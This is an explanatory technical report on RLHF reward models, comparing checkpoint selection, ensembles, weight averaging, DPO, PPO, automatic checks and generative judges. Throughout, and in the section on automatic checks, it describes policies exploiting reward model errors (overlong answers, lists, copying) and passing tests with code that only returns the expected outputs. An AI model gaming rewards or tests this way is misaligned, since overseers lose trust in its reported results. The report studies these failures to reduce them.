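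Best-of-n can't show whether a reward model's scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n, even though it may train a policy very slowly.

A best-of-n test can also miss reward models that fail under heavier optimisation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested 3-billion-parameter reward models on a 1-billion-parameter policy, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Three of its baselines performed similarly under best-of-n, but two quickly got worse during PPO.

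### Trial runs

The most direct test is to train the policy briefly against each reward model checkpoint and compare the results. This can reveal slow learning, early exploitation, and a mismatch between the policy and the reward model.

A short trial run may still favour the wrong checkpoint. When Coste and colleagues used reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, the policy learned more slowly than with smaller ones, so they doubled the run to 6,000 steps. The longer run made the advantage of their ensembles over single reward models clearer. Trial runs may also produce similar results for different checkpoints, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models of quite different accuracy led to similar PPO results.

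*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a similar choice for a model that compresses text for coding agents. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out passages. Step 2,200 scored best by a small margin, but they released step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. Four tests is a small sample, and this wasn't a reward model, but the example shows why a developer might not choose the checkpoint with a small lead on an offline measure.

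### What the tests cost

The table shows the estimated cost of choosing among five checkpoints with a 7-billion-parameter policy, assuming $10 per GPU-hour and $0.10 to $1.55 per human comparison. For best-of-16 and the trial runs, people compare each checkpoint's answers to 500 prompts with the starting policy's answers, which takes 2,500 comparisons.

| Test | Computation | Human comparisons | Total |
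|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | $20 | 1,000 | $120 to $1,570 |
| Best-of-16 on 500 prompts | $90 | 2,500 | $340 to $3,970 |
| Five trial runs of 50 PPO steps | $6,000 | 2,500 | $6,250 to $9,880 |

The first two computation figures are based on Coste and colleagues' report that generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. That is 0.2 GPU-seconds per answer, or about 4 GPU-seconds when scaled up to a larger policy and 1,000-token answers. The trial-run figure is scaled up from Li and colleagues' timings for a 4-billion-parameter policy, with time added for the reward model. All three figures are rough, and smaller batches would reduce the computation needed for the trial runs.

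Fresh comparisons cost more if no partly trained policy exists, because a trial run to train one adds about $1,200. If an AI judge labels the comparisons at one or two cents each, labelling costs at most $50 and most of the total is for computation.

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these tests will reliably separate nearly equal checkpoints. A sensible order is to discard the checkpoints with clearly worse held-out loss, run best-of-n on the rest, and do trial runs only on the best two or three.

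### Averaging the scores of several reward models

Instead of looking for the best reward model, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues did this with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and whose held-out losses didn't predict which would overoptimise when used alone. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. An invented example shows the difference:

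| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Answer A ranks above B under the mean because of a single high score, but B ranks above A under the two conservative rules. The minimum needs no tuning, but it can be too conservative.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the reward models had 44 million. In best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. With 25% of the training labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was about 75%. With these noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but using the conservative rules did not.

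The benefit looks smaller in direct comparisons than in these percentages. With noisy labels, the ensemble's chosen answer had a higher gold score than a single model's only about 58% of the time. For the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the figure was 72% to 74%, so the advantage didn't disappear with size.

In PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough, with little loss of performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. With the small penalty, the ensembles stayed stable even when the team extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, so the exact stopping point would matter much less.

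An ensemble needs no extra labels, but training five 7-billion-parameter reward models costs about $290, compared with $58 for one, and holding them in memory takes 70 GB instead of 14 GB. Running the five models one after another to score answers makes the PPO step used for the trial-run estimate about 25% longer. Four models may be enough, since Coste and colleagues usually found little difference between four and five.

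### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. Their ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds usually did best. When 3-billion-parameter reward models were used to choose summaries, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% for an ensemble whose members had different ones.

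But every member of an ensemble could make the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained against an ensemble, roughly half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source.

The team's explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but poorly far from it. All five models may wrongly give high scores to summaries far longer than any they trained on, and because the models agree, the estimated uncertainty stays low.

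Few developers can pretrain a language model five times. Using base models from different families might have a similar effect, but the policy mismatch that Malik and colleagues found could offset the gain. Comparisons also leave each model's zero point undefined, so a minimum or median across models is meaningless unless the developer aligns their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues aligned them by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two answers' scores.

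Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In some designs, the members share one base network, and each has its own output layer or LoRA adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model merged from several expert sub-networks, reviews these designs and cites a comparison in which the LoRA version was better at preventing exploitation.

### Averaging the weights

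A developer can average the weights of several reward models instead of running them all. The averaged model takes no more memory or scoring time than any one of the originals. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout. They also started the runs from different checkpoints of the fine-tuned starting model.

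Averaging the weights of two neural networks would normally produce a useless network. It works here because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close enough together that the averaged model is at least as accurate as the originals are on average. The team also argues that averaging weights reduces the effect of memorised labelling errors, since each training run memorises them differently, whereas averaging the models' scores preserves them.

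A summarisation policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, according to an automatic preference measure. Averaging six or ten models instead of two raised the peak and delayed the decline. However, the averaged models must share pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a source of shared errors.

Ramé and colleagues got worse results when they averaged checkpoints from a single run, although this takes even less compute and might avoid having to choose one checkpoint. Early checkpoints were less accurate, and late ones were too similar for averaging to help much.

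### Retraining as the policy changes

New comparisons can also correct the reward model during policy training. The developer trains the policy for a while, collects comparisons of its latest answers, retrains the reward model and then resumes training the policy. The comparisons used to identify a bad checkpoint can become training data in the next round, but they can't then serve as held-out data.

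Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their PPO formula. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance d, the gold score becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is βd log k. In the earlier invented example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72. Four rounds would raise the score at that distance to 3.24.

This is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up, and the team left testing both assumptions to later work. Keeping the coefficients constant may also require as many new labels in each round as in the first. Four rounds of 100,000 comparisons would cost four times as much as one, while splitting 100,000 comparisons into four rounds would give the first reward model only a quarter of the data.

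### Stopping the policy instead

If the reward model is good enough for light optimisation, the developer can keep it and stop training the policy early. A KL limit is the cheapest stopping rule because it needs no further labels. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a policy with a KL divergence of 4 after 100 steps would reach about 16 after 200.

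The limit is hard to choose because the best value depends on the reward model and the training algorithm, so the developer has to find it in a pilot run with human ratings or a trusted judge. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a policy partway through training may not be the best one possible at its KL divergence. They therefore trained separate policies almost to convergence with different penalties instead of taking checkpoints from one run.

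A second reward model gives a more direct warning. The developer trains two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, updates the policy with one and stops when the other's score begins to fall. Bai and colleagues used such a pair at Anthropic in 2022. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Training each model on half the data may do little harm. Going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the √(log M) term in the rule of Aouad and colleagues by only 3%.

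The second scorer needs to differ from the first in more than which share of the labels it was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues rated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and a general language model that was not trained on them. The language model's ratings showed more overoptimisation, so the larger reward model's ratings had understated the decline in quality.

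*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) accounts for length, a known source of bias, when choosing a policy checkpoint. It shortlists checkpoints whose reward is statistically close to the best, then narrows the list using a reward corrected for length. It chooses on one set of prompts and reports results on another.

Another method takes less compute because it uses only the training log. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, took the training questions on which the policy was least certain of its answers and picked the checkpoint with the highest recent reward on them. They tested it on mathematics with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. After training on school mathematics, one model scored 20.2% on a harder test with this method and 18.2% when they chose the checkpoint by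 validation reward. Another model scored 20.3% with this method and 21.5% with validation reward. Many of the differences were within the variation between seeds. The method also relies on the training reward, so in RLHF it could favour a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

### Does choosing a checkpoint optimise against the scorer?

Using a scorer to choose a checkpoint optimizes for that scorer, so its errors could be exploited just as the reward model's are. This pressure is weak when there are only a few checkpoints. Picking the best of five is best-of-n with n = 5, which has a KL divergence of log 5 − 4/5 = 0.81. The developer makes that choice once for the whole policy, whereas best-of-12,500 reaches 8.4 on every prompt. The policy also never trains on the scorer's output, so it can't learn from it which answers the scorer overrates.

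Suppose the checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the scorer adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about what 500 prompts would give. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of five checkpoints will on average score 3.5 points above the mean, but its true win rate will be only 1.6 points above the mean. With 100 checkpoints, its score will average 7.5 points above the mean and its true win rate 3.4. Choosing from more checkpoints therefore gives a better one on average, even though its score overstates its true win rate by more.

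When a second scorer is used to pick a checkpoint, its independence from the reward model matters more than the number of checkpoints compared. In an invented example, five successive policy checkpoints have true win rates of 60%, 64%, 62%, 57% and 50%. A scorer that shares the reward model's bias towards long answers might rate them at 60%, 66%, 70%, 73% and 75%, so picking the highest-rated checkpoint would select the worst one. Policy training has already searched for responses that the reward model scores highly, so even a choice among five checkpoints can go wrong. Comparing fewer checkpoints doesn't fix this, but it might help to have people, or a judge with different training, make the final choice.

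## Can the policy be trained on the comparisons directly, without a reward model?

The policy can be trained directly on human comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses nearly the same loss as a reward model. DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, and its results are often close. When researchers trained policies with both methods on the same five datasets, PPO's average benchmark score was 0.7 points higher. A separate reward model is most useful for scoring answers and prompts that the comparisons don't cover. Training without one still requires deciding when to stop, because a DPO policy can start getting worse before it has finished one pass over the data.

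### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective as PPO, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer, π_ref(y|x), by e^(r(x, y)/β), which grows with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

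Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective also shows why π* is the best policy. The objective for any policy π becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

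Here is an invented example with three answers and β = 1:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy | log(best policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 52.9% | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29.2% | −0.03 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 17.9% | −1.03 |

The last column equals the reward minus log Z (1.03 here). The gaps between the answers are still exactly 1, so the two sets of probabilities are enough to determine which answer is better and by how much.

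A developer can't use the first formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

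The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy.

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The margin is then 0.14 and the loss 0.626. To reach a margin of 1, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 22,000, compared with only 2.7 if β is 1. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model.

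Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update is weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.05 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 3, and 0.95 when it is lower by 3. When the team removed this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

### What DPO leaves out

DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. It needs a reference model, but no reward model, critic or new answers during training. Most of the memory saving comes from dropping the critic.

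DPO also saves time because it doesn't generate answers or run and update a critic, which together took 370 of the 582 seconds in Li and colleagues' timings of a PPO step. A DPO pass needs about 6 operations per parameter per token for the policy and another 2 for the reference model. For 7 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, DPO would cost about $77 on the earlier assumptions, compared with $58 for training a reward model of the same size. The $77 covers the finished policy, while training a policy with the reward model would add to the $58.

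DPO also has fewer settings to get wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as the method's main advantages.

### The early results

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In their most controlled experiment, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

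On Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not in the training data, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

These results were strong for a method the team had hardly tuned, but the PPO baselines may have been weak. For dialogue, the team tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with no preference training. They used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO instead, and DPO did about as well or better.

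PPO is sensitive to these details. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems and improved the PPO set-up one step at a time. The table shows the share of introductory problems the model solved within five attempts.

| Set-up | Solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
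| Also normalising the advantages | 38.1% |
| Also using larger batches | 42.3% |
| Also updating the reference model gradually | 44.4% |

An advantage is the gap between the reward and the critic's prediction. With the basic set-up, PPO did severe damage. A comparison using only that set-up would have favoured DPO for reasons unrelated to reward models.

### DPO and PPO on the same comparisons

The fairest test gives both methods the same data and starting model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model and five datasets of up to about 61,000 comparisons each. It evaluated the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

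| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant. The overall gap on Anthropic's human comparisons was only 0.1 points. PPO was better at coding on every dataset, but the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other on four of the five. On the fifth, a set of votes by Chatbot Arena users, PPO scored 79.4 for safety and DPO scored 67.3.

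The data mattered much more than the method. Across the same five datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from better comparisons than from switching to PPO.

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model would increase PPO's lead over DPO. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on either a larger mixture or UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. A model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback scored 61.0 on average.

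| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | School mathematics after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger UltraFeedback reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16, but it raised the average after PPO by only 0.6 points, mostly because of higher scores in mathematics. Even with this much larger reward model, PPO was less than two points ahead of DPO. Both reward models trained on the mixture led to slightly worse policies than the small UltraFeedback one.

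In Malik and colleagues' later experiments, the difference nearly disappeared. A DPO version of their 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 60.3 across nine tests. The nine PPO runs with a well-matched reward model and policy scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and only two scored higher than DPO. The PPO figures come from each run's best checkpoint, which gives PPO a small advantage. Language models labelled most of the comparisons in these experiments and in UltraFeedback, so the results may not carry over exactly to human labels.

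Xu and colleagues found much larger gaps. The dialogue and safety rows below are for 7-billion-parameter models, and the programming row is for a 34-billion-parameter model. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers, a scorer labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs.

| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
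| Share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Competitive programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In the programming test, PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, and the DPO run learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, so the result, though striking, isn't evidence for training a reward model. The dialogue and safety tests are closer to ordinary RLHF, because PPO used reward models trained on comparisons. In those tests, DPO's answers were almost as safe as PPO's but considerably less helpful.

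### Answers outside the data

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against DPO. They prove that every policy PPO can find by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that minimises the DPO loss.

If a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, the best policy for it under the KL penalty also has the lowest possible DPO loss. This follows from the derivation of DPO, which shows that the policy's implicit reward differs from the reward model's score only by a constant for each prompt. The policy therefore predicts the comparisons as well as the reward model does.

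For the second half, they use an example with three possible answers and one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| PPO policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A policy that DPO allows | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If the policy writes the first answer with probability a and the second with probability b, the DPO loss is log[1 + (b/a)^β]. It is lowest when b is 0, for any positive a. The third answer doesn't appear in the loss, so a policy that writes it 90% of the time can still fit the data perfectly. PPO can't produce this policy because the reference model never writes the third answer, which makes the KL penalty infinite.

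The example depends on that exact zero, but a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model wrote the third answer one time in a million and β were 0.1. A reward model that scored the third answer about 1.5 points above the first would then lead PPO to the same bad policy, and the single comparison provides no evidence against such a score. The proof therefore doesn't establish a strict difference between the two methods for real language models.

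PPO and DPO still differ in practice. PPO generates answers as it trains, so if an unusual answer becomes common, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it directly. DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset. Suppose the probability of the chosen answer falls from 10% to 5% and that of the rejected answer falls from 10% to 0.5%. The DPO loss improves because the ratio between them has grown tenfold, but 14.5% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared.

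In a small test by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, attribute the problem to too few constraints. Each comparison constrains only the relative probability of two answers, and a dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Many policies therefore reach the same lowest loss, and some of them put most of their probability on answers outside the data. When the team trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences, DPO and two related methods all gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

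A fall in the chosen answers' probability isn't always a bad sign. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers are already about as likely as they can be on average, and almost any change from the reference model makes them less likely. In the team's experiments, the policies improved at first as these probabilities fell, and got worse only when the probabilities fell further.

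The risk is greatest when the starting policy writes answers unlike those in the comparisons. In another of Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, the starting policy was trained on a different dataset, and DPO produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the starting policy on safe answers from the comparison data raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.

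### Why a reward model might help

It isn't obvious why training a reward model first should help, since both methods learn what the labellers want from the same comparisons and nothing else. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they would reach the same policy. Any advantage must come from how the models learn from limited data, or from what a developer can do with the reward model afterwards.

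The simplest explanation is that a reward model can label new answers. As the policy improves, it makes new kinds of mistakes, and a reward model can penalise them if it generalises well enough. PPO can also use prompts that nobody has labelled. When Ivison and colleagues trained policies on prompts from a school mathematics dataset, scoring the answers with 70-billion-parameter reward models, the best policy's accuracy on the matching test rose from 46% to 62%. But their 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results on prompts unlike its training data, and a broader mix of prompts didn't improve average performance.

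Generating answers may also help PPO teach step-by-step reasoning. Ivison and colleagues' PPO policies were much more likely than their DPO policies to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain PPO's lead in reasoning. If a policy sometimes reasons step by step and answers better when it does, PPO can reinforce the habit even if the comparisons contain few examples of it.

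A separate reward model may also generalise better than the policy's implicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and a second 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues both argue this. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise describes DPO as trading some generalisation for simplicity. A plausible reason is that the implicit reward adds up changes in the probability of each token, so it depends on the exact wording. A reward model computes its score from an internal summary of the whole answer, which may be similar for two answers that say the same thing in different words.

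In 2025, Swamy and colleagues proposed the related explanation that a scorer may be simpler to learn than a generator. For example, a program can check a finished sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, but filling in the grid takes a search. If people's preferences follow a rule that is simple to check, a reward model might learn the rule from a modest number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning can then find answers that satisfy it, using as many generated answers as necessary. DPO has to learn how to write good answers from the comparisons alone.

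This argument should apply less to tasks where judging an answer takes nearly as much knowledge as writing it. That may be one reason PPO's lead varies so much between tasks, although none of the comparisons above tested this directly.

Some of PPO's advantage over DPO may come from its critic rather than the reward model. The critic lets PPO give different tokens in an answer different amounts of credit, whereas DPO pushes up the probability of the whole chosen answer and pushes down that of the whole rejected answer.

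### Online DPO

Developers can keep DPO's loss and still train on new answers. Online DPO, the method in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, collects new judgements at every step, while iterative DPO collects them in large batches. Both methods work without a critic but need a judge, which is often a reward model trained on the original comparisons.

Xu and colleagues' dialogue results show roughly how much the new answers matter. On the independent reward model's scale, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO (0.067 of 0.107). When GPT-4 compared answers directly, PPO beat ordinary DPO 42% to 30% and iterative DPO 36% to 28%, with the rest ties, so PPO's lead shrank by only about a third. On both measures, part of the benefit people attribute to PPO comes from having a reward model label new answers.

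In the safety test, iterative DPO matched PPO's share of safe answers, but its answers were still much less helpful. Labelling new answers is therefore not enough to make DPO equivalent to PPO.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues raised the possibility of using the DPO policy's own implicit reward to label new answers, which would avoid the need for a separate judge. But if the policy has learned to overrate an answer outside the training data, its own labels will reinforce the mistake.

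### When to stop DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that it isn't safe to keep training with DPO until the loss stops falling, even though DPO trains no separate reward model that the policy could exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation comparisons, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell, as in ordinary RLHF.

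With small values of β, which let the policy move furthest from the reference policy, most runs did best after a quarter of an epoch. A falling learning rate would favour the final checkpoint, so if these runs used one, the early peak is even more convincing. The smallest model started to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest was less affected.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

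The team also tested two related losses, IPO and SLiC, which differ from DPO in what they do once the model ranks a pair correctly. DPO keeps increasing the margin, though more and more weakly. SLiC stops increasing it at 1. IPO aims for a margin of exactly 1 and reduces it if it goes higher. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimised less, which fits the idea that ever-growing margins are part of the problem. SLiC did about as well as DPO.

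Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed which checkpoint was best. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy correlated little or not at all with the win rate. For IPO, the two correlated weakly, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. The paper describes these measures as training statistics, so loss on held-out comparisons might identify the best checkpoint somewhat better. However, a reward model's held-out loss predicts policy quality poorly when the differences are small, and there is no clear reason to expect DPO's held-out loss to predict it better.

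The team also tried adding a penalty to discourage DPO from favouring long answers, but the policies still overoptimised, possibly more than before.

The problem also appears in practice. The December 2025 report on Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, says early stopping matters in preference tuning.

A developer who uses DPO therefore still has to judge the policy's own answers at several points in training, starting well before the end of the first epoch. At the prices given earlier, having people judge five checkpoints on 500 prompts each would cost between $250 and $3,875. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, that is more than the DPO run itself costs.

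## Can a general language model or an automatic check replace the trained reward model?

For tasks with a checkable answer, a program can replace the reward model and is usually more reliable. For other tasks, a prompted language model can now rank answers about as accurately as the best small reward model, but each judgment costs roughly 10 to 35 times as much. Most published pipelines from 2025 and 2026 use automatic checks where they can. For other tasks, several developers have moved from reward models that return a single number to language models that write out their judgments.

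### Automatic checks

An automatic check is a program that tests whether an answer is right. It compares the policy's final number with the stored solution to a mathematics problem, or runs the policy's code on test cases. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training the policy on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this method keeps the objective of RLHF and replaces only the reward model.

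With an automatic check, the developer doesn't have to pay for comparisons or for training a reward model, and has no reward model checkpoint to choose. But the developer does need problems with known answers, good test cases and somewhere safe to run untrusted code. Setting up a safe place to run code can be a large project. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its language models, describes a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once on one cluster.

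An automatic check, where one exists, can be much more accurate than any model. Some prompts in RewardBench 2 include constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", and Malik and colleagues used short programs to check which answers complied. The best reward model in their ranking picked the one compliant answer out of four only about two-thirds of the time.

The main limit of an automatic check is that it covers only some tasks. No program can tell whether a letter of condolence is tactful, for example. A check can also miss faults in the answers it does cover. A policy still gets the full reward if it gives the right number after an unreadable explanation, or if it writes code that simply returns the expected outputs for the five inputs in the test. Developers who use a check don't have to decide when to stop training a reward model, but they still have to decide when to stop training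 the policy.

### Generative judges

A generative judge can grade answers that a program can't. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes between prompting an off-the-shelf model to compare answers and training a model to write judgements before it chooses. Only a prompted judge avoids the need for labels and a training run. With a trained judge, someone must still decide when to stop training, and Raychev and colleagues found that their more accurate reasoning judges usually led to worse policies.

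Developers often give the judge a written list of criteria, called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews work that uses rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without automatic checks, such as creative writing.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (*Open Rubric System*, 2026) argue for written criteria over scalar reward models. A scalar model compresses many qualities into one number, so nobody can see which quality produced the score, and a policy can exploit any shortcut the model has learned. Developers can read written criteria and correct them without retraining.

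Their judge is an ordinary language model that follows a general guide. It lists the important differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria for that particular pair, and gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 to 2. A separate calculation then combines the verdicts, using the weights w:

score = (sum of w × v) / (sum of w).

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3, and brevity and tone have a weight of 1 each. If one answer is slightly more accurate (+1), much longer (−2) and equal in tone (0), its score against the other is (3 − 2 + 0)/5 = 0.2. To limit the number of comparisons during reinforcement learning, the method picks one answer from each group at random and compares the rest with it. A group of 16 answers then needs 15 comparisons instead of 120.

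The method still uses human work. Experts wrote the first version of the guide, and an automated search then edited it to agree more often with about 2,000 human comparisons. At the earlier prices, those comparisons would cost $200 to $3,100, a fiftieth of the cost of 100,000 comparisons. The search also has a version of the checkpoint problem, because the guide with the highest accuracy on those pairs may not train the best policy.

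Adding more criteria to a prompt doesn't necessarily make a language model a better judge. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill-RM* with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, the model averaged 83.9 on three reward model benchmarks. Pasting a whole collection of rubrics, checklists and scoring rules into the prompt lowered the average to 81.0. When the model instead followed a written procedure and opened only the material relevant to each case, the average rose to 86.2.

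### The cost of a million verdicts

A GRPO run that generates 16 answers to each of 62,500 prompts needs a million verdicts. With 1,000 tokens per answer, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters uses

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 1,000 × 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^19 operations.

At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, this takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 GPU-hours.

A judge of the same size as the reward model reads the same answers and then writes 500 tokens about each. This takes only 1.5 times as many operations, but writing is much slower than reading. Li and colleagues' timings imply that a 4-billion-parameter policy writes about 2,700 tokens a second per GPU, so an 8-billion-parameter judge might write about 1,350. At that rate, writing 500 million tokens takes 103 GPU-hours, and reading the answers brings the total to 114.

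*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) assumes an H100 costs $2 an hour, compared with the $10 used so far, so the table gives both prices. The last row is for a judge scaled up to the size of Qwen3.5-27B.

| Scorer | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar reward model | 11 | $22 | $110 |
| 8B judge, 500 tokens per verdict | 114 | $230 | $1,140 |
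| 27B judge, 500 tokens per verdict | 385 | $770 | $3,850 |

A judge could easily cost more. Many judges compare two answers at a time and process each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the verdict. This more than doubles the cost of each comparison. A method like Jia and colleagues' also has the judge write out differences and criteria before giving a verdict, which may take far more than 500 tokens.

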